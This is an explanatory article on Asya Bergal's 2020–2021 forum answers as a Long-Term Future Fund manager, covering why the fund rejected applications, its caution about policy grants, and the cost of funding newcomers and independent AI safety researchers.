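# Asya Bergal's public answers as a Long-Term Future Fund manager, 2020–2021

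## The fund, the question threads and Bergal's part in them

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. It was part of EA Funds, a donation platform that came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The fund was longtermist, meaning its managers saw improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. It started in 2017 and has since closed. Its last managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* why they were stepping back. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and links to it in the notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

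In 2020 Asya Bergal, a researcher on the future of AI, joined the committee that chose the fund's grants, and in 2021 she became its chair. In both years she answered questions from donors and applicants on the EA Forum, effective altruism's public discussion site. They asked why the fund turned applications down, whether it made sense to pay individuals to do AI safety research on their own, and how much more money the fund could use.

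### How a grant round worked in 2020

The money came from donors, most visibly through the EA Funds website. For some time the site had suggested a default split between its funds, so a donor could support the LTFF without choosing it. A 2020 survey found that some donors were surprised at how many grants went to AI risk, and EA Funds changed the site so that donors had to opt in to each fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *September 2020* (2020) describes the change. Income could also arrive in large single gifts. In early 2019, after a month of open applications, the fund received an unexpected gift of about $715,000, and the managers reopened the form for another two weeks, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's (2019) write-up of that round.

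The fund took applications from anyone three times a year. The chair assigned them to the managers, who scored and discussed them, and the average score largely determined the outcome. In 2020 all the managers were volunteers with other work to do. They could not pay grantees themselves, only recommend grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed EA Funds. CEA did its own due diligence and required grantees to report how they had spent the money. Bergal later counted 211 applications and 34 grants for 2020. The grants totaled about $1.3 million, or a little under $40,000 each on average.

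After each round, the fund published a payout report that listed every grantee with the sum and a one-line description, and the managers then explained their reasoning under their own names. In September 2020, for example, Bergal wrote up a $30,000 grant to Gavin Taylor, who wanted to use computer modelling to find out whether tuned pulses of light could shake viruses apart. She said she had largely deferred to colleagues who knew physics and biological risk, and that she still had no good way to compare such a narrow project with others the fund might support. In the same round the fund gave $75,000 to AI Impacts, a nonprofit that researches how AI is likely to develop. Bergal worked there as a contractor, so she stayed out of the discussion and the vote, and another manager wrote the explanation.

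Some people would not apply if it meant a detailed public account of their grant. The managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, and in November 2020 they made their first anonymous grant, to a PhD student in technical AI safety. To make up for the lost accountability, they asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no tie to the fund, to review the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) reported his opinion and his main worry, that the student might leave safety work after graduating. As chair, Bergal eventually made public reporting optional and stopped requiring the long payout reports. But those reports exist for 2020 and 2021, so readers can compare her answers with actual grants.

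### Bergal's roles and their dates

Bergal writes in her essay *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she joined the fund in June 2020. The fund announced her appointment in its September payout report, where the managers wrote that she had worked on the July round as a trial before Matt Wage, then the chair, confirmed her as a permanent member. The dates are consistent if her trial began in June, but neither account confirms this. Adam Gleave, a PhD candidate in technical AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, joined at about the same time, after a trial in March. The fund wanted managers with a background in AI safety and strategy because it expected more good applications in those areas and had just lost one manager, Alex Zhu.

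At AI Impacts she had worked on empirical projects and on questions of AI strategy, including when advanced AI might arrive. She also wrote summaries and opinions of research papers for the AI Alignment Newsletter, and had begun forecasting computer hardware progress at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Before all this, she researched whole brain emulation, animal welfare and biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in this community.

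Bergal became chair in February 2021, after Wage left. Helen Toner had also left by late March. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *May 2021* (2021) lists Bergal, Gleave and Oliver Habryka as the regular team, with three "guest managers" (Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen) who served temporarily under close supervision. Within a year of joining, Bergal was running a committee on which only Habryka had served longer than she and Gleave had.

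On her forum profile, under the username abergal, she describes herself as a Program Associate at Open Philanthropy and chair of the LTFF, with half her time on AI and half on building the effective altruism community. She must have written this after February 2021, but she doesn't say when she started at Open Philanthropy. The timing matters a little when reading her answers, because in December 2020 she was a part-time volunteer with about six months of grantmaking experience, and her main work was research. By the time she wrote the profile, grantmaking was also her profession.

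Bergal announces in her essay that she is stepping down as chair and plans to spend her remaining time in the role on hiring. She refers to the eight months since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which dates the essay to the summer of 2023. By then she had replaced the fund's three rounds a year with applications at any time. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the managers received 878 applications and made 263 grants, though most of them still worked only three to ten hours a week. She compared the fund's early culture to a "lively epistemic forum" and the later one to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Her answers from 2020 and 2021 therefore describe a much smaller operation, in which the managers discussed grants among themselves far more than they did later.

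### The December 2020 AMA and the threads around it

In September 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers promised an AMA ("ask me anything"), a public thread where they would answer readers' questions, and a document on how they made grants. They did so partly because donors and applicants had asked for more openness. The AMA ran from 4 to 7 December. The fund invited questions about how it evaluated grants, what it was keen to fund, how it coordinated with other donors and what it planned next. It also asked for complaints and reasons not to donate. Comments on the latest grants belonged under a separate post, and people could raise confidential matters by email.

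The team at the time was Wage, Toner, Habryka, Gleave and Bergal. Bergal, Gleave and Habryka, replying as managers, gave most of the answers, along with Jonas Vollmer. Vollmer had recently become head of EA Funds after advising the LTFF, and he reminded readers more than once that he was not a fund manager. The thread grew to 153 comments, some of them from people the fund had paid. Gavin Taylor of the antiviral study, for example, discussed research institutes that could administer grants for independent researchers, and mentioned the tax lawyer he had consulted in Brazil.

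Some of the thread was written after those four days. One reader began a question by acknowledging that the session was over. Another, PabloAMC, congratulated Bergal on a prize that one of her answers had since won, then asked how she would judge someone coming to AI safety from physics. Her reply, also written at some later date, is among the most useful things she wrote on the subject.

Several other threads are easy to confuse with this one. A new management team at the Long-Term Future Fund held an AMA on 20 December 2018, a year and a half before Bergal joined. A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, held the AMA of June 2021. The LTFF seems to have held none that year. The next LTFF one that can be found is *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, which Linch, calebp and colleagues opened with Bergal still among the listed authors. Her profile also includes a post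 labelled as an AMA, but it concerns two Open Philanthropy fellowship programmes.

Her 2021 answers are instead in the comments on an ordinary fund post. She published *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* on 29 March and had replied to readers there seven times by 10 April. Most of those replies went to one persistent critic, who posted as xccf and asked what the roughly 80% of applicants who got nothing were supposed to conclude. Every comment there still has a name and time on it, so it is clear who wrote what.

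### Whose answers they are

Attributing answers in the AMA requires more care. Some stored copies of the thread are missing the names of the people who wrote the longer replies, and the copy of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) thread on GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for the forum, has no names at all. Someone reading that copy may credit any of the confident statements beginning with "I" or "we" to Bergal, or to the fund as a whole.

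Most of the important answers can be traced to their writers. Bergal's list of reasons for rejecting applications also appears word for word among the comments on her profile. The December estimate that the fund could use $2 million over the following year is hers, because in March 2021 she called it her own previous guess. An answer about what she would not want to fund can be attributed to her because it opens by mentioning Adam Gleave, and Vollmer then agreed with "Adam and Asya". When a reader questioned an answer about renewing grants, Bergal began her response by saying that she could not speak for Adam, which shows that Gleave wrote the answer, although it used "we". There is no similar evidence for a reply calling this century "likely to be extremely influential", so attributing it to her would be guesswork.

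The acceptance rate is the figure most likely to be attributed to the wrong person. A reader asked what share of applicants got money to move into AI safety, and what share got money for independent AI safety research. Vollmer conceded that he was not quite answering the question and said the fund as a whole accepted about 15–30% of applications that were not obvious rejections. Nobody in the thread gave the two figures the reader wanted. Vollmer's range looks sound. Bergal's totals for 2020 give an acceptance rate of 16% for all applications, including obvious rejections, so the rate among the rest must have been somewhat higher. In March 2021 she expected to fund 20 to 30 of the 96 applications left after a first cut, or 21–31%.

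Even the answers that are certainly Bergal's give only her own view. In the AMA she described her list of things she would not fund as a personal take, said there was healthy disagreement among the managers, and added that the fund often supported projects at least one of them thought too weak. In a later comment kept on her abergal profile, she wrote more bluntly that the fund acted "more like a collection of fund managers than a single entity". She was replying to a critic of its record on policy grants, and she acknowledged that her own opinion had probably influenced the decisions a lot. As chair she also chose which manager led on which application. Her views from 2021 onwards are therefore better evidence of what the fund would do than those she gave as one volunteer among five.

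These replies were also quick and sometimes wrong. Vollmer first told applicants that 30 to 60 minutes was enough for an application if the project was already well developed, then on reflection changed this to one to four hours. Habryka promised to explain why he had cut back his time on the fund, but later reported that he had written a long rant for his colleagues and given up trying to make it publishable because the situation kept changing. In the March 2021 thread, Bergal said that the fund offered applicants one-off feedback. xccf answered that the rejection email said the opposite. She replied "Whoops" and explained that requests had overwhelmed the managers, who now gave feedback only on applications where one of them actively wanted to.

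## What the fund turned down, and why

Adam Gleave explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's AMA that the fund decided most applications in 2020 by scoring them from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. An application needed an average of 2.5 to get money. Gleave counted anything from 2.0 upwards as good, so the fund rejected some projects that its own managers thought were good.

If one manager gives a project 5 and the other four give it 2 each, the average is (5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2.6, and the fund makes the grant even though four of the five managers scored the project below the threshold. If one of those four instead expects slight harm and gives it −1, the average falls to 2.0 and the fund turns it down. Jonas Vollmer liked that averaging let "an excited minority" make a grant. But a single enthusiast can't do much alone, because even with a 5 from one manager, the other four have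 to average almost 1.9, so they must already be close to convinced.

Gleave wanted to look back at the grants that had most divided the managers, to learn whether the fund should seek more consensus or back anything that excited at least one of them. Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who later helped run the fund, wrote in its 2023 post on marginal grants that managers scored precisely only near the threshold. They put the threshold before November 2022 at 2.0, which fits Gleave's figure only if the threshold had dropped in between. Bergal writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that by then one manager evaluated most applications, with her as a second reader.

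### Her reasons for rejecting applications

When a reader of the AMA asked for the most common reasons for rejection, Oliver Habryka answered that most rejected projects had little to do with the long-term future. His example was a local charity that helps people recycle. He suspected that people were sending the same proposal to many funders.

Bergal set those cases aside. For the rest, she wrote, the main reason for rejection was that the project wouldn't be valuable enough for the long-term future even if the applicant did it well. Less often, she saw too little evidence that the applicant would do it well. She apologised for not being more specific, since the applications differed so much, and said that often a project simply looked less good than others the fund wanted to support. She then listed eight reasons that had each come up more than once.

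Five of the reasons are about value. Some projects would help in the medium term but not in the long term. Some applicants wanted to answer a question she thought unimportant, or had a good question but a poor way of answering it. To invent an example, someone might want to know when AI will outperform human engineers and propose interviewing a few startup founders. Others proposed a solution that didn't address the problem's real bottleneck, like a website to match students with AI safety mentors when there are hardly any mentors. And some wanted to write for readers she expected to react badly.

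The other three are about the applicant. A project might be worthwhile only if someone did it exceptionally well, and the applicant had no track record and no referee whose judgment she trusted. Or the applicant's earlier research on similar topics wasn't very good. The last concerned people who wanted money for movement-building, meaning recruiting and organising others, when several people had reported bad experiences with them. (She asked for less of a track record from people testing whether they were suited to AI safety.)

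If the main problem is the value of the idea, a distinguished applicant can still fail. Vollmer said the fund had declined professors, including one with tens of thousands of citations, because their plans seemed designed for some other goal. He thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same plans were also excellent for the long-term future.

In a later comment on her abergal profile, Bergal wrote that small changes to rejected proposals would not be enough. Managers would have to suggest new projects, or consider the person as a whole and whether a career change made sense, and the fund was not in a good position to do that kind of mentoring. She still encouraged people to reapply, and said that a rejected applicant who came back with more evidence was at least as likely to succeed as a newcomer with the same proposal.

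Some rejections came from the managers' limited time. Gleave wanted the managers to work closely with about 10% of applicants, mainly organisations that would depend heavily on the fund's money. He said that in about a third of those cases, the fund had declined because the managers didn't like the organisation's current direction, though a funder with time to get involved might have found it a good opportunity.

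### What she did not want to fund

Another reader asked what the managers were not excited to fund. Gleave gave two examples, organisations that seek influence without a clear plan for using it and movement-building that brings in more people but reduces quality or diversity. Bergal agreed with both and added three other examples.

- General improvements to science or technology, unless there was a strong case that they would especially help to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. She saw no strong case that faster economic growth would do so.
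- Work to limit climate change. She thought it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence or to add much to other threats that might, and plenty of people were already working on it. She could still imagine funding research that changed her mind.
- Most self-improvement projects, such as materials to help longtermists think about their personal problems. She knew of people who did this well, but expected most such proposals to be weak.

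Some donors disagreed with her view of climate work. In a survey that Gleave mentioned, many said they were disappointed that the fund didn't support such work, and EA Funds responded by adding a separate climate fund to its site.

The self-improvement item went against some of the fund's earlier practice. One commenter in the AMA sorted all the fund's past grants and found that rationality training, which teaches people to reason better, had received more than four times as much as work on pandemics. Five pandemic grants came to $114,000, so the training must have received over $450,000. Such training is close to what Bergal described, though not quite the same. In a 2023 AMA opened by Linch and colleagues, Habryka guessed that it was one of the two kinds of grant on which he disagreed most with the other managers.

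### Harmful projects and unlimited money

Ozzie Gooen, who was not yet a guest manager, asked which projects could do actual harm. In the Long-Term Future Fund thread, Bergal first listed work that speeds up a risky technology without speeding up safety even more. She also worried about teams that take over an area or a coordinating role and do a worse job than the next people to try would have. Clumsy approaches to policymakers could make them less willing to listen later, or lead them into bad decisions that are hard to reverse. She also listed movement-building that gives a bad first impression, projects likely to attract controversy, and projects that make it harder for others to try the same thing later. For instance, if a large outreach programme for high-school students went badly, parents would be much less likely to trust another one.

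She then argued that even a fund with infinite money should not back every project whose direct work does more good than harm on average. She reasoned that a movement tends to attract people like those already in it, so if longtermists want to attract people who do excellent work, they should mostly fund excellent work.

The argument depends on counting only the direct work. Suppose a project's findings do 1 unit of good, but it does 3 units of harm by making the field look mediocre and putting off a good researcher. The total is −2, so even a fund with unlimited money should refuse it. Bergal has pointed to a harm that is easy to leave out, but she hasn't shown that a fund should turn down projects that do good overall. The size of that harm must vary a lot, since a mediocre thesis that hardly anyone reads probably wouldn't put people off the way a weak series of public talks on longtermism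 could. She gave no evidence on how large the effect is, and said it hardly affected her decisions while the fund's money was limited. She also mentioned a simpler reason to hold back money, which is that it might do more good later.

Zhang and Parikh's 2023 post is a partial test, because it describes what the fund might support with more money and therefore a lower bar. At the lowest bar, they included $2,000 for a student to present a paper on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at a prestigious conference, even though the managers didn't think the research was particularly impactful. Bergal's argument counts against this grant, unless the conference would attract good people. Zhang and Parikh said the only projects they would reject regardless of budget were those they expected to do net harm, although with so much money they might prefer to start their own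 projects or save some of it.

Gooen objected to the idea that a team could do harm by being worse than the next one. He wrote that big companies often put an imperfect team on something urgent and move the people elsewhere if it fails. People expect nonprofits to last forever, so funders have to be very sure before they help start one, which he thought was severely limiting. He suggested larger organisations that could start and stop projects internally. He also proposed spending money on things that don't require a search for rare talent, such as advertising and assistants for researchers.

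Bergal replied that most projects would not be harmful, and that the case he raised was rare and mainly concerned work with policymakers or on the movement itself. She said the shortage of projects with a real chance of success held the field back much more than the risk of a project getting in a better team's way. She agreed with much of the rest of what he said. She guessed that longtermists had modelled their growth on academic fields, which build prestige slowly, and should become more like technology companies. She added that safety nets for people who shut down a project might help, though they could create bad incentives.

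Her answer is reasonable, but a shortage of promising projects doesn't show that caution is harmless. If people expect funders to be wary of new organisations, fewer will propose them, and the shortage will get worse. Bergal did take some of Gooen's advice. She credits him with the original idea of letting people apply at any time, which she considered the biggest change she pushed for as chair.

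### Beliefs that would have changed her grants

One reader asked which of the assumptions about the world behind these judgments were uncertain. Bergal said she expected most research on such questions to be too weak to change her decisions, and that she would rather see research that identified new things to fund. She then gave examples of beliefs that would have made a difference.

If she thought an AI system's abilities were "perfectly entangled" with its ability to learn what people want, she would be unlikely to fund alignment work, because capable systems would learn human preferences anyway. If she thought institutions had strong enough incentives never to build dangerous AI without taking every precaution, she would be unlikely to fund work on AI risk at all. If she thought another intelligent species similar to ours was almost certain to settle the part of the universe that humans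 could reach, she would be unlikely to fund work on existential risks other than AI. She didn't explain why she made an exception for AI. Presumably the other species would make good use of the space if humans died out, but a hostile AI might spread and get in its way.

She was also unsure whether work labeled movement-building helps the movement as much as good research does, and thought it might even harm the movement. If so, she would fund less of that work.

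She called her approach to technical questions "fairly unopinionated" and said she would fund any kind of AI safety work that a large enough group of smart researchers would find promising. If she became certain that very advanced AI was coming soon and would consist of large neural networks, like those behind today's chatbots, she would be unlikely to fund speculative work on other routes to it. She was less sure what she would do if she became convinced of the opposite, since research on current systems might still help build the field.

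Her conditions are extreme, using words like "perfectly", "certain" and "overwhelmingly". A manager who funds every application that meets a set standard doesn't need precise probabilities for these beliefs, because without near-certainty there is still a case for funding some work on each side. A modest change in the evidence, even on a question this basic, would therefore have left her grants much the same. She said weaker evidence would matter more if the fund had more good applications to choose between.

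### The higher bar for work with policymakers

Bergal was much less permissive about policy. In the 2020 AMA, one of the managers estimated that the fear of serious harm affected fewer than 10% of decisions, but a larger share in some areas, including policy. On 12 August 2022, a former grantee called Sam published *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* under the username weeatquince (2022). He argued that the fund invited policy applications but almost never funded attempts to influence policy, least of all new ones.

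The only public example Sam could find was a 2019 grant to his own project, a group in the British parliament concerned with future generations. The fund had rejected five other applicants he knew of, including three groups that wanted to start think tanks. All five had seemed competent to him, and one later got money elsewhere. Some applicants had heard that there were serious risks which nobody could specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. Staff had also told Sam that the bar for policy was higher. He accepted that bad projects could do damage, but thought that funders ignored the harm from doing nothing, such as missing the chance to change policy during the Covid pandemic.

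Sam also wrote that he had spent an hour answering questions about whether policy work was any use. The interview turned out to be weak evidence of how the fund viewed policy work. Habryka replied that he had been the interviewer, that Sam's account was a caricature, and that he put similar questions to alignment researchers. Bergal added that Habryka was the manager most sceptical of policy work and had led on almost no policy applications. She had paired Habryka with Sam because she thought Sam would be open to a frank discussion. Sam corrected his post.

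In her main reply, written the same day, Bergal confirmed the central charge. She wrote that the fund regularly paid for policy research, but that she had a much higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers, and she stood by that bar. She could think of three grants to such projects in the past year, a tiny share of all the fund's grants, and two of the three went to new projects. She favoured people with policy experience, though she thought the twenty years Sam had mentioned was too much to require. Organisations in any field faced a higher bar than other projects because they might carry on after the fund lost faith in them, which is close to what Gooen had complained about two years earlier.

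Bergal said a policy project could go wrong in four ways: it might promote harmful policies, make an important issue partisan, make longtermists look incompetent or unpleasant to work with, or take up space that others could have used better. She also doubted the benefits. Many of the rejected projects were about AI, and she didn't think anyone had very good concrete requests for policymakers on that subject.

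Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several funders in the movement, disputed all four risks. He argued that so many interests compete over any law that a newcomer will rarely get a bad one passed. He said longtermist donors had just backed Carrick Flynn, a Democrat, in a congressional primary without longtermism becoming a partisan issue. He also thought that incompetent people would achieve nothing and so do little damage, and that one more group would hardly crowd out the others.

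On 15 August Bergal agreed that the first two risks were very unlikely for most grants, but she stood by the other two. She said people can use up a policymaker's attention and leave a bad impression without getting any policy passed, and she had seen other longtermists stay out of an area because they felt someone was already working on it. She disagreed mainly about the benefits, and said she couldn't remember rejecting a policy project that seemed to have a huge upside. This is a stronger defence than her list of risks, but outsiders can't easily check it because they can't see the applications. Sam answered in September that none of the applications he knew about had focused on AI, and he pointed to a database of more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk. He conceded that policy work might still achieve little, especially on AI in Britain. Bergal did not reply in the thread.

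The way the managers used outside advice widened the gap between policy and research. In AI safety research, Bergal would fund work if enough experts liked it, even if others didn't. In policy, Habryka said, one negative opinion from an expert was probably enough to stop a grant. Sam had warned that this could block nearly everything if advisers objected for different reasons. If three advisers would each reject half of all projects, for unrelated reasons, only an eighth would get through. Habryka answered that the managers rarely asked more than one or two people, but admitted they might ask more on policy. Bergal reported a surprising amount of disagreement among policy experts, so a project's chances depended a good deal on whom she asked. Poor research mostly wastes money, while a poor policy project can make life harder for other people in the field. That justifies some extra caution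 about policy, but it doesn't show that the fund had the right amount.

When a reader complained that all four managers listed on the fund's website had computer science degrees and none had worked in policy, Bergal replied that the page was out of date and that Rebecca Kagan had joined. Kagan had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and political campaigns. She had left the fund by the summer of 2023.

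It is harder to tell whether the grants changed. In 2023, Zhang and Parikh gave invented but representative examples of grants. One was $50,000 for a consultant to advise a new existential risk division at an American think tank, which they placed among the projects the fund would support even with much less money than it wanted. Lawrence Chan, then a manager, said that year that he wanted to see more well-thought-out AI governance projects than the fund was getting. But nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about them, according to Habryka, and the managers often passed the good ones to private donors. The published grants therefore can't show how many policy projects got money with the fund's help.

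## Paying individuals to enter AI safety and to work independently

Bergal was far more willing to take a chance on newcomers to AI safety research than on people who wanted to talk to policymakers. She explained this most fully in her reply to PabloAMC, a physicist. He asked how she would judge the track record of someone whose PhD was in another subject, and whether she would expect any record in AI safety. He found it hard to tell how good his own research was.

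### How she would judge a physicist

In the Long-Term Future Fund thread, Bergal said she definitely didn't expect newcomers to have done AI safety work before. One of her reasons for rejecting applications was that some projects were only worth doing exceptionally well, but she said this didn't apply to a physicist's first steps in AI safety. She thought most of the value would come from supporting someone who might become very good, and much less from the first piece of work.

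When assessing technical PhDs, Bergal considered their academic credentials, their references and whether their research was impressive for its field. She also gave a lot of weight to the proposal, which had to make sense and show an understanding of the topic, and to her own impression after talking to the applicant. A newcomer therefore had to know enough about AI safety to write a sensible plan, but didn't need to have published anything on it.

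Bergal thought her bar for these applicants was lower than her bar for research proposals from people she already knew. A former manager, commenting on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* in 2023, described nearly the opposite: the managers had so little time that they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so known applicants were "much more likely to be funded". Both accounts could be true, since a lower bar doesn't help unknown applicants much if nobody has time to find out whether they meet it.

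### The price of finding a researcher

Bergal set a low bar for funding tests of fit because a test costs little compared with its potential benefit. If the person turned out to be good, she wrote, she had in some sense paid for "a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research".

In an example with invented numbers, ten people each get $50,000 to spend a year trying out AI safety research, and one turns out to be good. Finding that person has cost $500,000. If the new researcher then works for 20 years, the search has cost $25,000 per year of research, which looks cheap before other costs are counted. The table adds those one at a time, also with invented figures.

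| What the calculation includes | Cost per researcher gained | Cost per year of research |
|---|---|---|
| Ten grants of $50,000, one success | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Half of the successes would have entered the field anyway | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Half of the others never find a job or a mentor | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| A salary of $100,000 a year for 20 years | $4,000,000 | $200,000 |

In the third row, the fund has made 40 grants and found four good researchers. Two of them would have entered the field without its help, and one of the other two has left because the field had no place for them. The fund has therefore spent $2 million to gain one researcher, not including that person's future salary.

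The second row may even be too generous. Adam Gleave wrote in the fund's May 2021 report that he expected its PhD grants had usually just got people into a programme sooner. In that round the fund gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Elders had received five offers, but was ineligible for most British funding and would have had to wait a year to apply for the rest. Starting a year earlier has some value, but much less than a lifetime of research.

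In *Prometheus's Shortform*, a grantee who writes as Prometheus describes planning to work on AI since 2015 and choosing a computer science degree for that reason. After putting off the work for years, Prometheus left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 and took a grant from the fund to study for a year. Someone that determined might eventually have made the move without a grant, but perhaps much later.

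Gleave's rule of thumb in the same report helps judge whether $200,000 is too much for a year of research. He would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, still slightly in favour at $100, and leaning against it at $200. At 2,000 working hours a year, the last row of the table comes to $100 an hour, so Bergal's argument barely holds under these assumptions. It is weaker if AI systems take over most of this research after ten years, because the shorter career raises the cost to $150 an hour.

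The grants could be a better deal than they look in the table. A test might cost much less than $50,000, and a good researcher might go on to train others.

But the nine people who don't succeed may do some harm. In the March 2021 thread, the critic xccf preferred to fund anyone above a certain level of talent and worry less about the project. Bergal replied that the fund did weigh talent heavily, and sometimes paid for work it found less exciting to support someone's career. She wouldn't fund on talent alone, because she worried that weak work puts good people off a field. She cited a study of how fields grow, in which cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) never won over mainstream scientists.

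xccf was unconvinced, and answered that even academics reviewing finished papers often miss the best ones, so a small team judging plans was likely to filter out unusual thinkers. This is a fair worry about any grantmaker, but Bergal's concern about weak work is also a problem for her own argument, since most tests of fit will produce some. The harm is probably small if people spend the year studying and showing drafts to a few researchers, and larger if they feel they must publish to get their next grant.

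### Independent work as a bridge or a career

Someone who passes the test still needs a way to keep working when the grant ends. The reader who asked the first question in the AMA worried that people would get one grant and then go back to safer work in universities or established organisations.

Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew grants for people who were making strong progress, as it had just done for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk. But the bar tended to be higher for a renewal than for a first grant, because the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, and by the time of a renewal it could see which ones had. He also thought a period of independent work could help people get hired. Employers are wary of risky candidates because firing people is bad for morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant gives such candidates the chance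 to build a portfolio.

Linda Linsefors, who was working on ways to support independent researchers, objected that organisations had too few openings for everyone who wanted to help. Entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence that a person couldn't do the work well. Bergal agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work.

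The shortage of jobs also affects her argument about lifetimes of research. If each job already has ten good candidates, a grant that produces an eleventh adds very little, because whoever gets the job takes it from someone nearly as good. The grant adds a whole career only if the newcomer is much better than that person or can do useful work without the job. Bergal's enthusiasm for newcomers therefore depends partly on her view that people can do good research on their own.

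Gleave was more doubtful about that. He agreed about the competition, and said he often saw universities reject extremely talented applicants for AI PhDs who would have got in a few years earlier. He was glad to fund people who didn't quite meet the hiring bar but probably would soon. But he didn't want a large share of the field to work independently for the long term, because organisations offer structure and mentorship. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. He suspected most independent researchers were less productive than they would be in an organisation, although other managers thought the opposite, citing bad incentives in universities and companies.

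Elsewhere in the Long-Term Future Fund thread, he estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff properly, so one with 20 people could add two to six. He still expected this growth to overtake the supply of new talent in three to seven years, and the share of the fund's grants going to individuals to fall eventually. He thought the best option for most junior people in the meantime was a PhD on any AI topic with a good supervisor, followed by a move into safety work.

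Linsefors answered that people had already proved they could manage alone. She said that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She described an organisation as, in a way, just a group of formerly independent researchers who had settled into working together. She also thought that personal connections could grow more flexibly than formal employment, and that too much competition for jobs would push people to chase whatever helped their careers.

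Her example shows that people can succeed without a mentor, but not how often they do. The founders are visible because they succeeded, and anyone who tried the same thing and gave up is much harder to find. The founders also started when the field was nearly empty, so it was easier to do something new. Gleave said he would become more excited about long-term independence if independent researchers formed flourishing communities, which is a fairer test because it covers people who aren't exceptional.

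Working independently also involves paperwork for taxes and health insurance. In the AMA, Steven Byrnes compared joining a small research institute, which can act as a formal employer, with taking a grant as a self-employed person in the United States. By his figures, he would have been worse off at the institute, even before counting its overheads. He added that people who wanted to avoid the paperwork could ask for a slightly larger grant.

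### Not enough mentors

Bergal had already called mentorship a bottleneck in December 2020. She wrote in the AMA that organisations could take on more inexperienced people if they had more capacity to guide them. The only remedy she knew of was to fund very good people to start organisations and become mentors. She was optimistic because existing organisations knew about the problem and were working on it.

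In a reply written by 10 April to comments on her post of 29 March 2021, Bergal said the fund was not well placed to mentor the people it rejected. She thought there were "probably lots of people who could be doing useful direct work" if the community had the resources to direct them. Another commenter, xccf, suggested that people who apply for independent projects want to carry out their own ideas, so they should need less direction than new employees. Bergal replied that organisations also choose many of their employees for being self-directed, and that she knew of both employees and independent applicants to the fund who had benefited greatly from mentorship.

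This makes her encouragement to reapply less useful. In December she had told rejected applicants "Please apply!" and said that an earlier rejection wouldn't hurt their chances. But rejected newcomers usually got no feedback from the managers, so they had to work out for themselves what evidence to gather.

The fund could at least pay other people to provide some guidance. In spring 2021 it gave $85,000 to AI Safety Camp, where selected applicants try out AI safety research. Oliver Habryka, who had worried for years that the camp lacked experienced mentors, surveyed some past participants before recommending the grant. He still found little mentorship, but some alumni reported very substantial benefits, and at worst they thought the camp had been a slightly less valuable use of their time than what they would otherwise have done. Habryka chose whom to ask, and people who had left the field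 in frustration may have been less likely to reply.

### What the fund did in spring 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants in the period covered by its May 2021 report, and several show how the managers treated newcomers and independent researchers in practice.

Bergal's own clearest bet on a career was a biosecurity grant of $18,000 to Toby Bonvoisin, for the first seven months of a doctorate at Oxford on how viruses spread in hospitals. He needed the grant because his offer had come too late for other funding. She didn't think the topic was especially important for preventing global catastrophes, but she wrote that funding someone's career development means betting that they will later do longtermist work. She didn't know him, so she called to ask about his motives and plans, and his answers persuaded her. This is very close to the method she described to PabloAMC.

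Adam Shimi was the closest match to PabloAMC's situation. He had just finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing and received $60,000 for a year of independent AI safety research. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, noted that other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work only six times, though one paper had appeared at a top conference. Gleave relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, especially a review of what it means for a system to pursue goals. He said he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research. It helped that Shimi wanted a job but had struggled to find one during the pandemic, and that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and guest manager, was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Hubinger did not vote on the grant. The grant fits Gleave's idea of a bridge, but Shimi already had the kind of record that Bergal said newcomers didn't need.

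Marc-Everin Carauleanu had much less of a record. He received $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans and what that might mean for AI alignment. Hubinger wrote that the grant was speculative and that none of the managers knew much about Carauleanu. But he liked the project, thought it showed good research taste, and was reassured by talking to Carauleanu. The grant was also small enough that it could be worth making even with a very low success rate, since twenty like it would cost about as much as one of the $50,000 grants in the example above.

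Tegan McCaslin received her third grant from the fund, $80,401, to continue her independent research on AI forecasting. Her earlier work included a comparison of bird and primate brains and a draft report on how the efficiency of evolution compares with that of deep learning. Daniel Eth, another guest manager, thought she had chosen ambitious questions that academics were likely to avoid, but he doubted that working alone was the best option for her. He warned that independent researchers can lose touch with what a field needs, get little feedback and struggle to find readers. He thought her work had received less attention than it deserved and advised her to share more of it unfinished.

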